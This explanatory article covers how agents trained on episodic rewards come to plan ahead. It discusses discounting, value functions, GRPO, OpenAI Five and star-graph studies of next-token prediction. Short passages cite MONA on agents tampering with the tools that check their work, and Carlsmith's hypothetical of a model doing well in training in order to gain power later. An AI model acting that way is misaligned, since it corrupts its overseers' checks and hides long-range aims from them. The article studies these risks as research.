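# Long-horizon planning in AI agents trained on episodic rewards

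## What do episode, reward and planning mean?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a web browser or a code repository, to complete a task. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The program attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. The attempts are usually episodes, meaning that each has a definite end, after which the environment returns to a starting state and the score no longer changes. Long-horizon planning means choosing what to do now by working out where it may lead many steps later. It is not obvious that training on separately scored episodes should produce such planning, or how far ahead the resulting agents would look.

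The question matters for safety as well as usefulness. Many valuable tasks, such as software engineering, take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of the same name, argues that longer tasks also make oversight harder, because an agent has more opportunity to tamper with the tools that check its work and to learn strategies that humans cannot evaluate.

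Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of good examples, such as transcripts with correctly formatted commands. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, which are scored, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this order as the general case for tool-using agents, with a reward only at the end of each attempt.

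Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give figures for the later stages in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model that solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. They ran the model ten times on their training tasks and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts whose code passed the tests, which raised the success rate to about 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

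### A coding agent, from first command to final score

Each episode for this agent starts with a copy of a code repository in an isolated sandbox and a written description of a bug. The agent issues a command, for example to list the files, open one or replace a few lines. The computer runs it and returns the output, and the agent issues another. A command called "submit" ends the episode. Tests then run on the code, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not.

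The state is the complete condition of the environment at a given moment, including every file and running process. The agent never sees all of it. It receives observations, the text its commands return, and chooses each action based on the history of its earlier actions and observations. The policy is the rule for making this choice, written $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of taking action $a$ given history $h$. In a language-model agent, the policy is the network itself, and training the agent means changing its policy. A rollout is one complete attempt generated during training.

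A reward is a single number that the environment issues after an action. The return is what the rewards add up to from a given point until the end of the episode. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, write it in the simplest case as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T,$$

where $T$ is the final step; many algorithms also shrink the later terms by a discount factor. For the coding agent every term except the last is zero. The return is therefore the same whether one counts from the first file listing or from the last edit, and it reveals nothing about which of the two mattered. (In the actual training, Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew once an attempt ran past a set number of steps.)

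An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result. Developers can add step rewards, which arrive during the episode. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a coding agent partial credit when it opens a file relevant to the bug or repairs a failing test, and takes credit away when it breaks something that used to work.

The boundary between agent and environment and the reset between episodes both matter for any discussion of long horizons. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even if the agent fully knows how it works. On this view, the scoring of the code lies outside the agent. After a reset, each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. Suppose the agent fixes a bug with tangled code that would slow down next month's work. The next episode starts from a fresh repository,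 so no reward reflects the tangle. Sutton and Barto contrast such episodic tasks with continuing ones, which have no natural end point, such as operating a robot with a long working life.

### What counts as a step

Mathematically, a step can be any successive stage of decision-making and need not be a fixed interval of time. Three choices of step are common for language-model agents.

The smallest is the token. The state is then the text so far, and the action is the next token. A command such as "open parser.py" becomes a short chain of actions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

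$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k} \pi(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}).$$

At this scale the reward is very sparse. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns the reward only to the last token the agent writes in the entire attempt, and zero to every earlier token.

A more natural unit for an agent that uses tools is the turn, which is one complete reply or tool call followed by the environment's response. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates why with a text adventure game, which executes "go south" only once the command is complete. Farquhar and colleagues similarly define a step as ending when a reward or environment response arrives that the policy could take into account, so individual tokens inside a reply are not steps. Counting turns gives far fewer steps than counting tokens. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning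 to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods assign credit to actions, cites a coding set-up in which an average attempt took about 64 turns and consumed about 131,000 tokens.

The largest unit is the whole task. Some systems have a model write the complete fix for a bug in one pass, without running commands. If the entire reply counts as one action, the task has a single step. *SeeUPO* (2026) equates this case with a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, makes one choice and collects one reward.

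The same training run can therefore have an immediate reward at one scale and a distant one at another. A model learning to solve competition mathematics, for example, might be rewarded for a correct final answer. This reward is immediate when counted in replies, because the model gives only one, but it can be very distant when counted in tokens. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the reward comes after the last token. Golubev and colleagues regard the token-level description of such problems as a degenerate case, since the environment provides no feedback between tokens. This is a fair point about learning to react to surprises, but it applies less to looking ahead, because the early lines of a proof still have to suit the later ones.

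The same is true of the coding agent, one level up. Its reward is delayed relative to a turn, since opening the right file is rewarded only when the tests run many turns later. Relative to the whole task, the reward is immediate, and nothing that happens to the code after the tests run can change it. A description of an agent's training as "long-term" or "myopic" is therefore incomplete without the unit, such as a turn or a task.

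### Three different horizons

The word "horizon" is similarly ambiguous, because it can describe a task, a training method or a trained agent, and the three horizons can differ. The task horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the amount of time, that a task requires. The optimisation horizon is how far ahead rewards count when training adjusts an action. The goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes are that the trained agent acts to bring about.

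The task horizon can differ from the optimisation horizon and the goal horizon. Suppose a developer rewards a chess program for each piece it captures and trains each move only on the immediate reward. Winning still takes dozens of interdependent moves, but the optimisation horizon is one move. The program will probably acquire an equally short goal horizon and capture whatever it can on the current move. Sutton and Barto warn that rewarding captures can produce a program that captures pieces even when doing so loses the game.

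In other cases, only the optimisation horizon is short. Farquhar and colleagues propose training each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Imagine a coding agent rewarded this way for writing thorough tests before it writes any code. Its optimisation horizon is a single turn, but its task horizon and goal horizon are both long if the task takes fifty turns and the agent aims throughout to finish the program. Farquhar and colleagues add that training with a short optimisation horizon can produce far-sighted behaviour even without this design, and give the example of models that are trained only to predict the next token but can write coherent paragraphs.

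The goal horizon is harder to define, because textbook reinforcement learning takes the agent's goal to be maximising reward and does not treat the goal horizon as a separate quantity. A trained network, however, may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. If coins were the only gold objects in its training environment, the model might have learned to collect anything gold. Both goals earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour only when the model encounters another gold object, such as a gold cupcake.

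What is true of a goal's content could also be true of how far ahead it extends. A model might perform well on every short training task because this helps it gain power later. Its tasks would be brief and its optimisation horizon would stop at the end of the episode, but its goal horizon would extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith considers arguments for and against such models emerging. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that neither the length of an episode nor the reach of its rewards determines by definition how far ahead an agent's goals extend.

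### Planning, habit and the difference between them

None of the three horizons measures planning. An agent trained on delayed rewards can complete a long task without considering the future at any point during it. A definition of planning therefore has to be based on what happens inside the agent when it acts.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer one that researchers can test. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

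- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

A coding agent would meet all three conditions if it considered fixing a bug in either the parser or the function that calls it, predicted that changing the calling function would break other features, and edited the parser for that reason. If it listed steps without estimating their effects, there would be no evaluation. If it made a careful plan but then issued unrelated commands, the plan would have no influence.

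The definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and some neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues' definition differs more from the usual sense in reinforcement learning, where planning requires an explicit world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns such a model and searches through its predictions before each move. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow. Researchers can therefore ask whether an ordinary network plans, but the question is harder to answer because there is no separate model to inspect, and any predictions have to be found inside the network. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes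 "background planning", in which a program consults a world model during training to improve its policy.

The main rival explanation for planning-like behaviour is habit, or what Bush and colleagues call "complex learned heuristics". Suppose the error message named the faulty file in most of a coding agent's training tasks. The agent could learn a routine of running the tests, opening the named file and editing it. An agent that plans might issue the same commands after considering other places for the repair and predicting that they would fail. On ordinary bugs, an observer could not distinguish the two agents by their commands alone. They might differ when another program automatically regenerates the named file. A planning agent that predicts the overwriting will edit the generator, whereas an agent following the routine will edit the named file and lose the repair when it is regenerated.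 Even this test is not decisive, because the training tasks may have included generated files, and a large enough set of habits will cover many unusual cases.

Habits can also help an agent much later. Running the tests before changing the code may help thirty turns later, and training on the full return will reinforce the habit for that reason. Farquhar and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as approximately solving the problem of maximising the return over the whole attempt, and refer to the "planning" implicit in the resulting agent. The agent need not predict anything when it acts, because training may have reinforced the habit for its later effects.

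An agent that deliberates before it acts can do so in written text or in its network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Many coding agents write out some reasoning before each command, and a person can read it. Deliberation in the activations is called latent, and it never appears as text. Written plans are easier to find, but they may not influence the action. To check whether they do, a researcher would have to change the text and see whether the action changes. Latent plans need the same kind of check by other means. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and writes nothing, so they altered its activations directly and observed whether it took a different route.

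## How does a reward at the end of an episode shape decisions at its start?

Whether an agent plans or relies on habits, its training has to connect early actions with later rewards. Reinforcement learning has two main ways to do this. A value function estimates how much reward still lies ahead in each situation, and training corrects earlier estimates using later ones. A policy gradient makes every action in a successful rollout more likely once the final score is known. For both methods, the developer has to decide how much a delayed reward is worth.

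### Discounting and the effective horizon

Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The return then becomes

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 1, delay costs nothing.

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or give it up for 10 points four steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth $10\gamma^4$ now, which is about 6.6 points when γ is 0.9 but only about 0.6 when γ is 0.5. The two options are equal when $10\gamma^4 = 1$, which gives a γ of about 0.56. Above that value, training favours waiting.

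A common rule of thumb is that rewards count up to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, calls the effective planning horizon. This figure is the sum of all the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and comes to 100 steps when γ is 0.99. A reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its value, so the horizon is not a cut-off. In the example above, a γ of 0.56 gives an effective horizon of just over two steps, yet the reward four steps away still breaks even because it is ten times larger. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contains all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. For a γ of 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, that is 459 steps.

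A higher γ does not always make an agent more willing to pursue a delayed gain. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork in which one branch yields 0 points, then 50, then −50. The branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to zero when γ is 0 or 1. The agent chooses this branch only at intermediate values of γ, where the gain still carries substantial weight and the later loss carries less.

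Developers also have reasons to keep γ below 1. In a task that never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite. The size of γ affects how stable learning is, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out. Looking further ahead helps only if the predictions are good, and *POMRL* finds that the best planning horizon is shorter when the agent has little data about its environment.

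The first of these reasons does not apply when episodes have a fixed end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the total is then finite without discounting, and that leaving γ out avoids a bias towards short-term rewards. But if the episode in the example stops after three steps, the 10 points are not included in the total. Waiting is then worth zero whatever the value of γ, so training favours taking the 1 point. A larger delayed reward could make up for discounting, but it would not help here because it would still arrive after the episode ends.

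### How a value function passes reward backwards

A value function, written $V(s)$, estimates the return that the agent will collect from state $s$ onwards if it keeps following its current policy. Temporal-difference learning improves this estimate after every step, without waiting for the episode to finish:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)].$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that difference to correct.

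In the example of the 10-point reward, with γ at 0.9, an agent that waits passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and collects the 10 points on leaving D. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 1, so that each update corrects the whole difference. On the first attempt, only the estimate for D changes, to 10. On the second, the step from C leads to a state with an estimate of 10, so C rises to 9. B rises to 8.1 on the third attempt and A to 7.29 on the fourth. The reward's effect on the estimates thus moves back one state per attempt. From the fifth attempt, waiting leads to a state with an estimate of 7.29, or 6.56 after one more step of discounting, which is better than taking 1 point. This works only if the agent tries waiting, because an agent that always took the 1 point would never discover the 10.

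Real tasks have too many states for a table of estimates, so a neural network usually approximates the value function and applies what it has learned to similar states. A coding agent's value network might learn that attempts tend to succeed once the agent has reproduced the bug. The command that reproduces the bug then earns credit as soon as it runs because it raises the estimate, even though the tests are still thirty turns away. The weakness of this method is that wrong estimates also spread. Errors can feed into future errors, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists as one of the difficulties of combining neural networks with such updates.

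### How a policy gradient credits a whole rollout

A policy gradient can do without these estimates. It adjusts the policy directly, using complete rollouts. Without discounting, the basic formula is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the average return, which training is meant to increase, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change to the network's parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely. The return $G_t$ scales that change. With an outcome reward, $G_t$ is the same at every step, so training reinforces the first file listing as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

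A reward at the end of an episode can teach an agent about its early actions because averaging over many rollouts separates the useful ones from the rest. Suppose a coding agent begins by reproducing the bug in 50 of 100 rollouts, and 30 of these pass the tests, compared with 10 of the other 50. The overall success rate is 0.4. Algorithms usually subtract such an average, called a baseline, from each score, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Reproducing the bug then has an average weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and skipping it has an average weight of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. An irrelevant action, such as opening the licence file, should appear at about the same rate in failures as in successes, so its weight should average out to roughly zero.

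The update could reinforce either a habit or a planning process, whichever produced the opening move, and it is calculated the same way in both cases.

Many algorithms combine policy gradients with value functions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, trains a value function alongside the policy. It reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the value function had estimated.

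### A worked example with GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without the value function. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which uses it to train a language model to play Go, describes it as widely used. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

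$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at a bug and only one passes, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

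Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. In the successful attempt, the first command and the final edit both receive +1.73, and so does any mistake the agent later fixed. If all four attempts opened with the same file listing, that listing receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a total of zero. If only the successful attempt and one failure began by reproducing the bug, that step receives a total of about +1.15. Comparing attempts within the group thus has the same effect as averaging over 100 rollouts, but on a smaller scale, and with only four attempts chance has a large effect. The sums are exact only when the attempts are equally long, because the original formula also averages over the tokens in each attempt, which gives each token in a longer attempt less influence.

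A success gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If two of four attempts pass, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single success would have an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. If all the attempts fail or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

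Two further terms keep the updates small. One limits how much a round of training can change each token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Neither depends on when a token occurs. The formula also has no discount factor, so a token at the start of a long attempt receives the full advantage however distant the reward is. In this respect, GRPO's optimisation horizon is the whole rollout. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that call tools while solving mathematical problems, and gives each attempt a single rule-based score.

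The reasons for leaving out the value function are partly practical. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) argues that such a function is difficult to train when only the last token earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, adds that GRPO saves memory by not needing another large network, but that developers often run it with many more attempts per prompt. With an outcome reward, however, GRPO cannot give a good early step more credit than a bad one in the same attempt. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, one of several ways to assign credit more finely.

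### OpenAI Five and the fourteen-minute horizon

OpenAI Five is the clearest historical example of training with a very long horizon. OpenAI built the system to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or around 20,000 times per game. It learned mostly by playing against itself, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a value function, and defeated the reigning world champions in April 2019.

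Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express γ as a horizon in game time by multiplying $1/(1-\gamma)$ by the length of a step. They raised this horizon from 60 seconds (γ ≈ 0.9978) to 14 minutes (γ ≈ 0.99984) during training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300, which matches the higher value.

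OpenAI (2018) reported slightly different values in a blog post about an earlier version, with γ rising from 0.998 to 0.9997. It gave the corresponding half-lives, the delays after which a reward loses half its value, as 46 seconds and five minutes. A half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon, so the horizons were about 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes.

These small changes to γ have a large effect over 20,000 steps. The table shows how much weight a reward at the end of a 45-minute game has at the first move. It includes a separate experiment in which Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning or losing.

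| Training run | γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, start | 0.998 | 67 seconds | practically 0 |
| Earlier version, end | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 0.2% |
| Main run, start | 0.9978 | 60 seconds | practically 0 |
| Main run, end | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 4% |
| Win-or-lose experiment | 0.99996 | 1 hour | 47% |

Even at the end of the main run, then, the reward for winning had little direct weight in the opening minutes. The agents learned their early play largely from rewards that came sooner, which Berner and colleagues gave for collecting gold, killing opponents and destroying towers. They kept the reward for winning fixed but reduced the others by 40% for every ten minutes of game time, because agents could earn more late in the game and training would otherwise have neglected the beginning.

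Training relied heavily on the value function to connect actions to rewards that came minutes later. The network's memory could be trained over only 16 steps at a time, about two seconds of play, and the machines that ran the games sent their data in segments of about 34 seconds. The advantage calculation relied mainly on rewards from the next 20 steps or so and used value estimates for later rewards. Berner and colleagues describe a similar process for a separate part of the network that predicted who would win. In the last segment of a game, this part was trained on the actual result. In every earlier segment, it was trained on its own prediction at the segment's end, so information about the result travelled backwards through the game.

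To test whether the longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with various horizons, including the original one as a control. Longer horizons produced a higher win rate, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. This is good evidence that training could use rewards several minutes away to improve earlier actions, but it does not show whether the agents formed plans. The last increase may also have been unnecessary, since a system the team retrained from scratch reached a win rate of over 98% against the original with a horizon that never exceeded 6 minutes.

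The win-or-lose experiment comes closest to a pure outcome reward. The agent learned much more slowly, but it came to beat a hand-written program consistently. After watching its games, Berner and colleagues had the impression that it played less effectively at the beginning and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. We would expect this if an agent trained on a final reward learns late decisions sooner than early ones, but the experiment was small.

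### Preparation stops paying at the boundary

Rewarding an agent at the end of an episode favours preparation earlier in that episode. If writing a test early on makes success more likely, both value functions and policy gradients can reinforce that choice.

The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that when an agent has a fixed number of steps, its best action can change as they run out. Writing a script that speeds up every later search may be worthwhile on turn 5 of 50 but a waste on turn 49.

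Episodic rewards give an agent no incentive to affect what happens after the episode ends. Temporal-difference learning has no later state whose value it can pass back, the policy gradient sums rewards only up to the final step, and GRPO compares the final score only with those of other attempts at the same task. The episode ends where rewards stop counting, which need not be where a segment of training data ends. OpenAI Five was trained on 34-second segments, but it could still learn from consequences beyond them because a value estimate at the end of each segment stood in for the rest of the game.

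The coding agent's tangled code, for example, causes trouble only after the tests have produced their score, so the reward does not directly discourage it. The agent may still learn to write tidy code if doing so helps it find its mistakes before submitting, and this habit may also benefit whoever maintains the program. But later maintenance can affect the update only if the developer extends the reward beyond the original task to include it.

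## Does a language model trained to predict the next token plan ahead?

Reinforcement learning can credit an early action with a result that arrives many steps later. Pre-training, which comes first for a language model, has no such result. The model goes through existing text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

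where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Every term scores one prediction of one token, so the objective seems to have the shortest optimisation horizon possible. Yet language models write programs and rhyming verse, in which the beginning has to suit the end.

### Why the objective is less short-sighted than it looks

People plan much of what they write, so predicting their text well involves anticipating where it is going. For example, in a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. If the noun is "accountant" in 70% of such sentences and "bookkeeper" in the rest, the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 70%. A model can arrive at that figure by anticipating the noun, so training it to predict one token can reward it for using information about a later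 one.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) sets out the general version of this defence. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as with the coding agent's commands, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce any kind of text, including a careful planner's. A sufficiently capable network could represent such a predictor, but this argument doesn't establish that training would find it.

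Most language models are transformers, which compute activations at every position in the text and let later positions use them through attention. The loss on a later token therefore depends partly on activations at earlier positions, and training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce that loss. Suppose a story mentions a locked drawer that becomes important 300 tokens later. Training can strengthen a computation at the word "drawer" that makes the later passage easier to predict, even if it doesn't help predict the next word.

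In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model does extra computation to help with future tokens, from "breadcrumbs", which are features it computes for the next token anyway that turn out to be useful later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) summarise the results across model sizes as showing that small models' activations held little information about tokens further ahead, while larger models' activations held a modest amount.

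The text is fixed during pre-training, so the model's predictions never change what comes next. Training can improve pre-caching, which prepares the model to predict later tokens, but it never rewards the model for choosing an early word that makes its own later writing go better. The coding agent from earlier is different because its first command affects what it sees next and whether the tests pass.

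### A small graph that defeats next-token training

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not consider this criticism decisive, because a program that checked the output and backtracked could correct the mistakes of a model whose individual predictions were good. Their concern is that training may not produce good predictions in the first place, and they designed a simple task on which it does not.

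The task uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the central node and the end of one path, and has to write out that path. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, give a small example with these connections:

2→6, 6→7, 5→1, 4→3, 4→2, 3→5

Suppose the start is 4 and the goal is 7. Two paths leave the start, 4→2→6→7 and 4→3→5→1, so the answer is 4, 2, 6, 7. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards. Only 6 leads to 7 and only 2 leads to 6, so the first move from 4 must be to 2.

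Next-token training breaks this answer into separate predictions. For each one, the model receives the correct answer up to that point, a practice called teacher forcing.

| Node to predict | Correct answer shown so far | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Finding out which branch ends at 7 |
| 6 | 4, 2 | Looking up the connection that starts at 2 |
| 7 | 4, 2, 6 | Looking up the connection that starts at 6 |

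Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. If the model chooses 3, the loss registers an error, but the next prediction still starts from 2. The model can get every later node right by looking up one connection at a time, without learning to find the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

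Once the model has learned the lookup, the loss on the later nodes falls to almost zero. The first choice still has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if the model guesses between two branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this remaining error gives the model too little guidance to learn to trace the path backwards, because the first node is correct only if every backward lookup is correct. A procedure with one faulty step ends at an arbitrary node and does no better than a guess. If each step had ten candidate operations, a chain of four would allow 10,000 combinations, and perhaps only one would reduce the loss. In general, the number of combinations grows as $|C|^l$ for $l$ steps and $|C|$ candidates. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes exponential time.

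Without the cheat, the model could have learned the procedure in stages from the later nodes. Predicting 6 from the goal alone takes one backward lookup, and predicting 2 takes two. The cheat also removes the incentive for pre-caching, because later losses train preparation at earlier positions only if it improves the later predictions, and a simple lookup already makes those nearly perfect.

The experiments support this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two models from scratch, a small transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They also trained GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text. They used 200,000 examples per experiment and trained the models until they fitted those examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by guessing, which is 50% of the time with two branches and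 20% with five. When the researchers started the models on a randomly chosen branch, the models almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained models to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Each node has only one predecessor, so the models faced no difficult choice, and even those trained from scratch learned the task. The networks could evidently carry out the backward search, but teacher forcing in the forward direction had kept them from learning it.

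This is convincing evidence that next-token training can fail on a task that requires very little planning, even with plenty of data, but it is weaker evidence about language in general. The star-graph examples contain nothing that would teach backward lookup separately, whereas ordinary text is varied enough that a model might learn the parts of a plan from different examples. Models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, which here would mean writing the reversed path first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that story-writing suffers from the same problem, because an author may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page.

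### Changing what the model has to predict

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct answer in the input with a row of identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens at once. The change usually made the task too hard for the models to fit even the training examples. On some of the easier graphs, however, they learned to solve new examples, including making the first choice correctly. In one experiment with GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal and later for those nearest the start, as we would expect if the model was learning to work backwards.

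Kitouni and colleagues changed the order of prediction. Ordinary training factorises text from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it. Their factorisation-agnostic method hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to recover them from the rest. With the path 4, 2, 6, 7, it might hide only the 2 in one round and both the 2 and the 6 in another, so the model practises short backward steps as well as long ones. Models trained this way solved the two-branch task 100% of the time, compared with 50% for next-token training. Training on sequences in both directions did not help with the forward task, where accuracy was 49%.

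The method gives the model a harder task, because predicting any token from any context is harder than predicting the next one. When Kitouni and colleagues trained models of the same size on Wikipedia passages, the factorisation-agnostic model was better than the next-token model at questions that reversed the order of the facts in the text (7.9% against 4.3%) but worse at questions that followed it (11% against 14%). They also report that it learned more slowly.

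*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Trelawney, a method that changes the training data but keeps the usual objective. It copies a piece of the later text and inserts it earlier, between two special markers. In the small graph, the training text could become 4, [6], 2, 6, 7, with the bracketed 6 as a subgoal. The subgoal never includes the first choice, which here is 2. Predicting the subgoal requires looking ahead, but once it is in the text, choosing the 2 takes one backward lookup. The training data also include unaltered examples, and at test time the model can either answer normally or write a subgoal first.

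The table gives the results for the version that picks a random piece of the path as the subgoal.

| Graph | Next-token training | Trelawney, normal answer | Trelawney, own subgoal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 branches, length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 branches, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 branches, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

The most interesting result for latent planning is that the model chose the right branch on the short graphs when answering normally, without writing a subgoal. Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that pre-caching or breadcrumbs might explain this. On the longer graph, the model succeeded only when it wrote the subgoal down, so its planning was partly in the text. The researchers also tried the method on a standard algorithm that finds groups of mutually connected nodes. Accuracy on the largest reported graphs,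 which had 15 nodes, rose from 27% to 48%.

These remedies show that the difficulty comes from the training signal and that fairly small changes can remove it in a toy problem. They are harder to apply to ordinary text, which has no labels showing which words are difficult choices or which later passage would make a useful subgoal.

### Why decoding a future word does not prove planning

The star graph shows what training can fail to teach. To find out what ordinary language models have learned, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. If a probe can identify a word that the model will write ten tokens later, the model may have planned that word, but the probe's success alone does not prove it.

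Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why this does not follow. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although counting in twos requires no plan. Probes can also find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a representation of a future word or concept to have two effects:

- in forward planning, it causes the model to produce that word or concept later;
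- in backward planning, it causes the model to write a context that suits the word before the word appears.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would count as backward planning only if the representation also helped cause the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

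Both this definition and the one that Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent require a plan to influence behaviour, but only Bush and colleagues also require the model to evaluate the plan by predicting its consequences. A language model could satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions with a learned association between a noun and its article.

### The rabbit and the carrot

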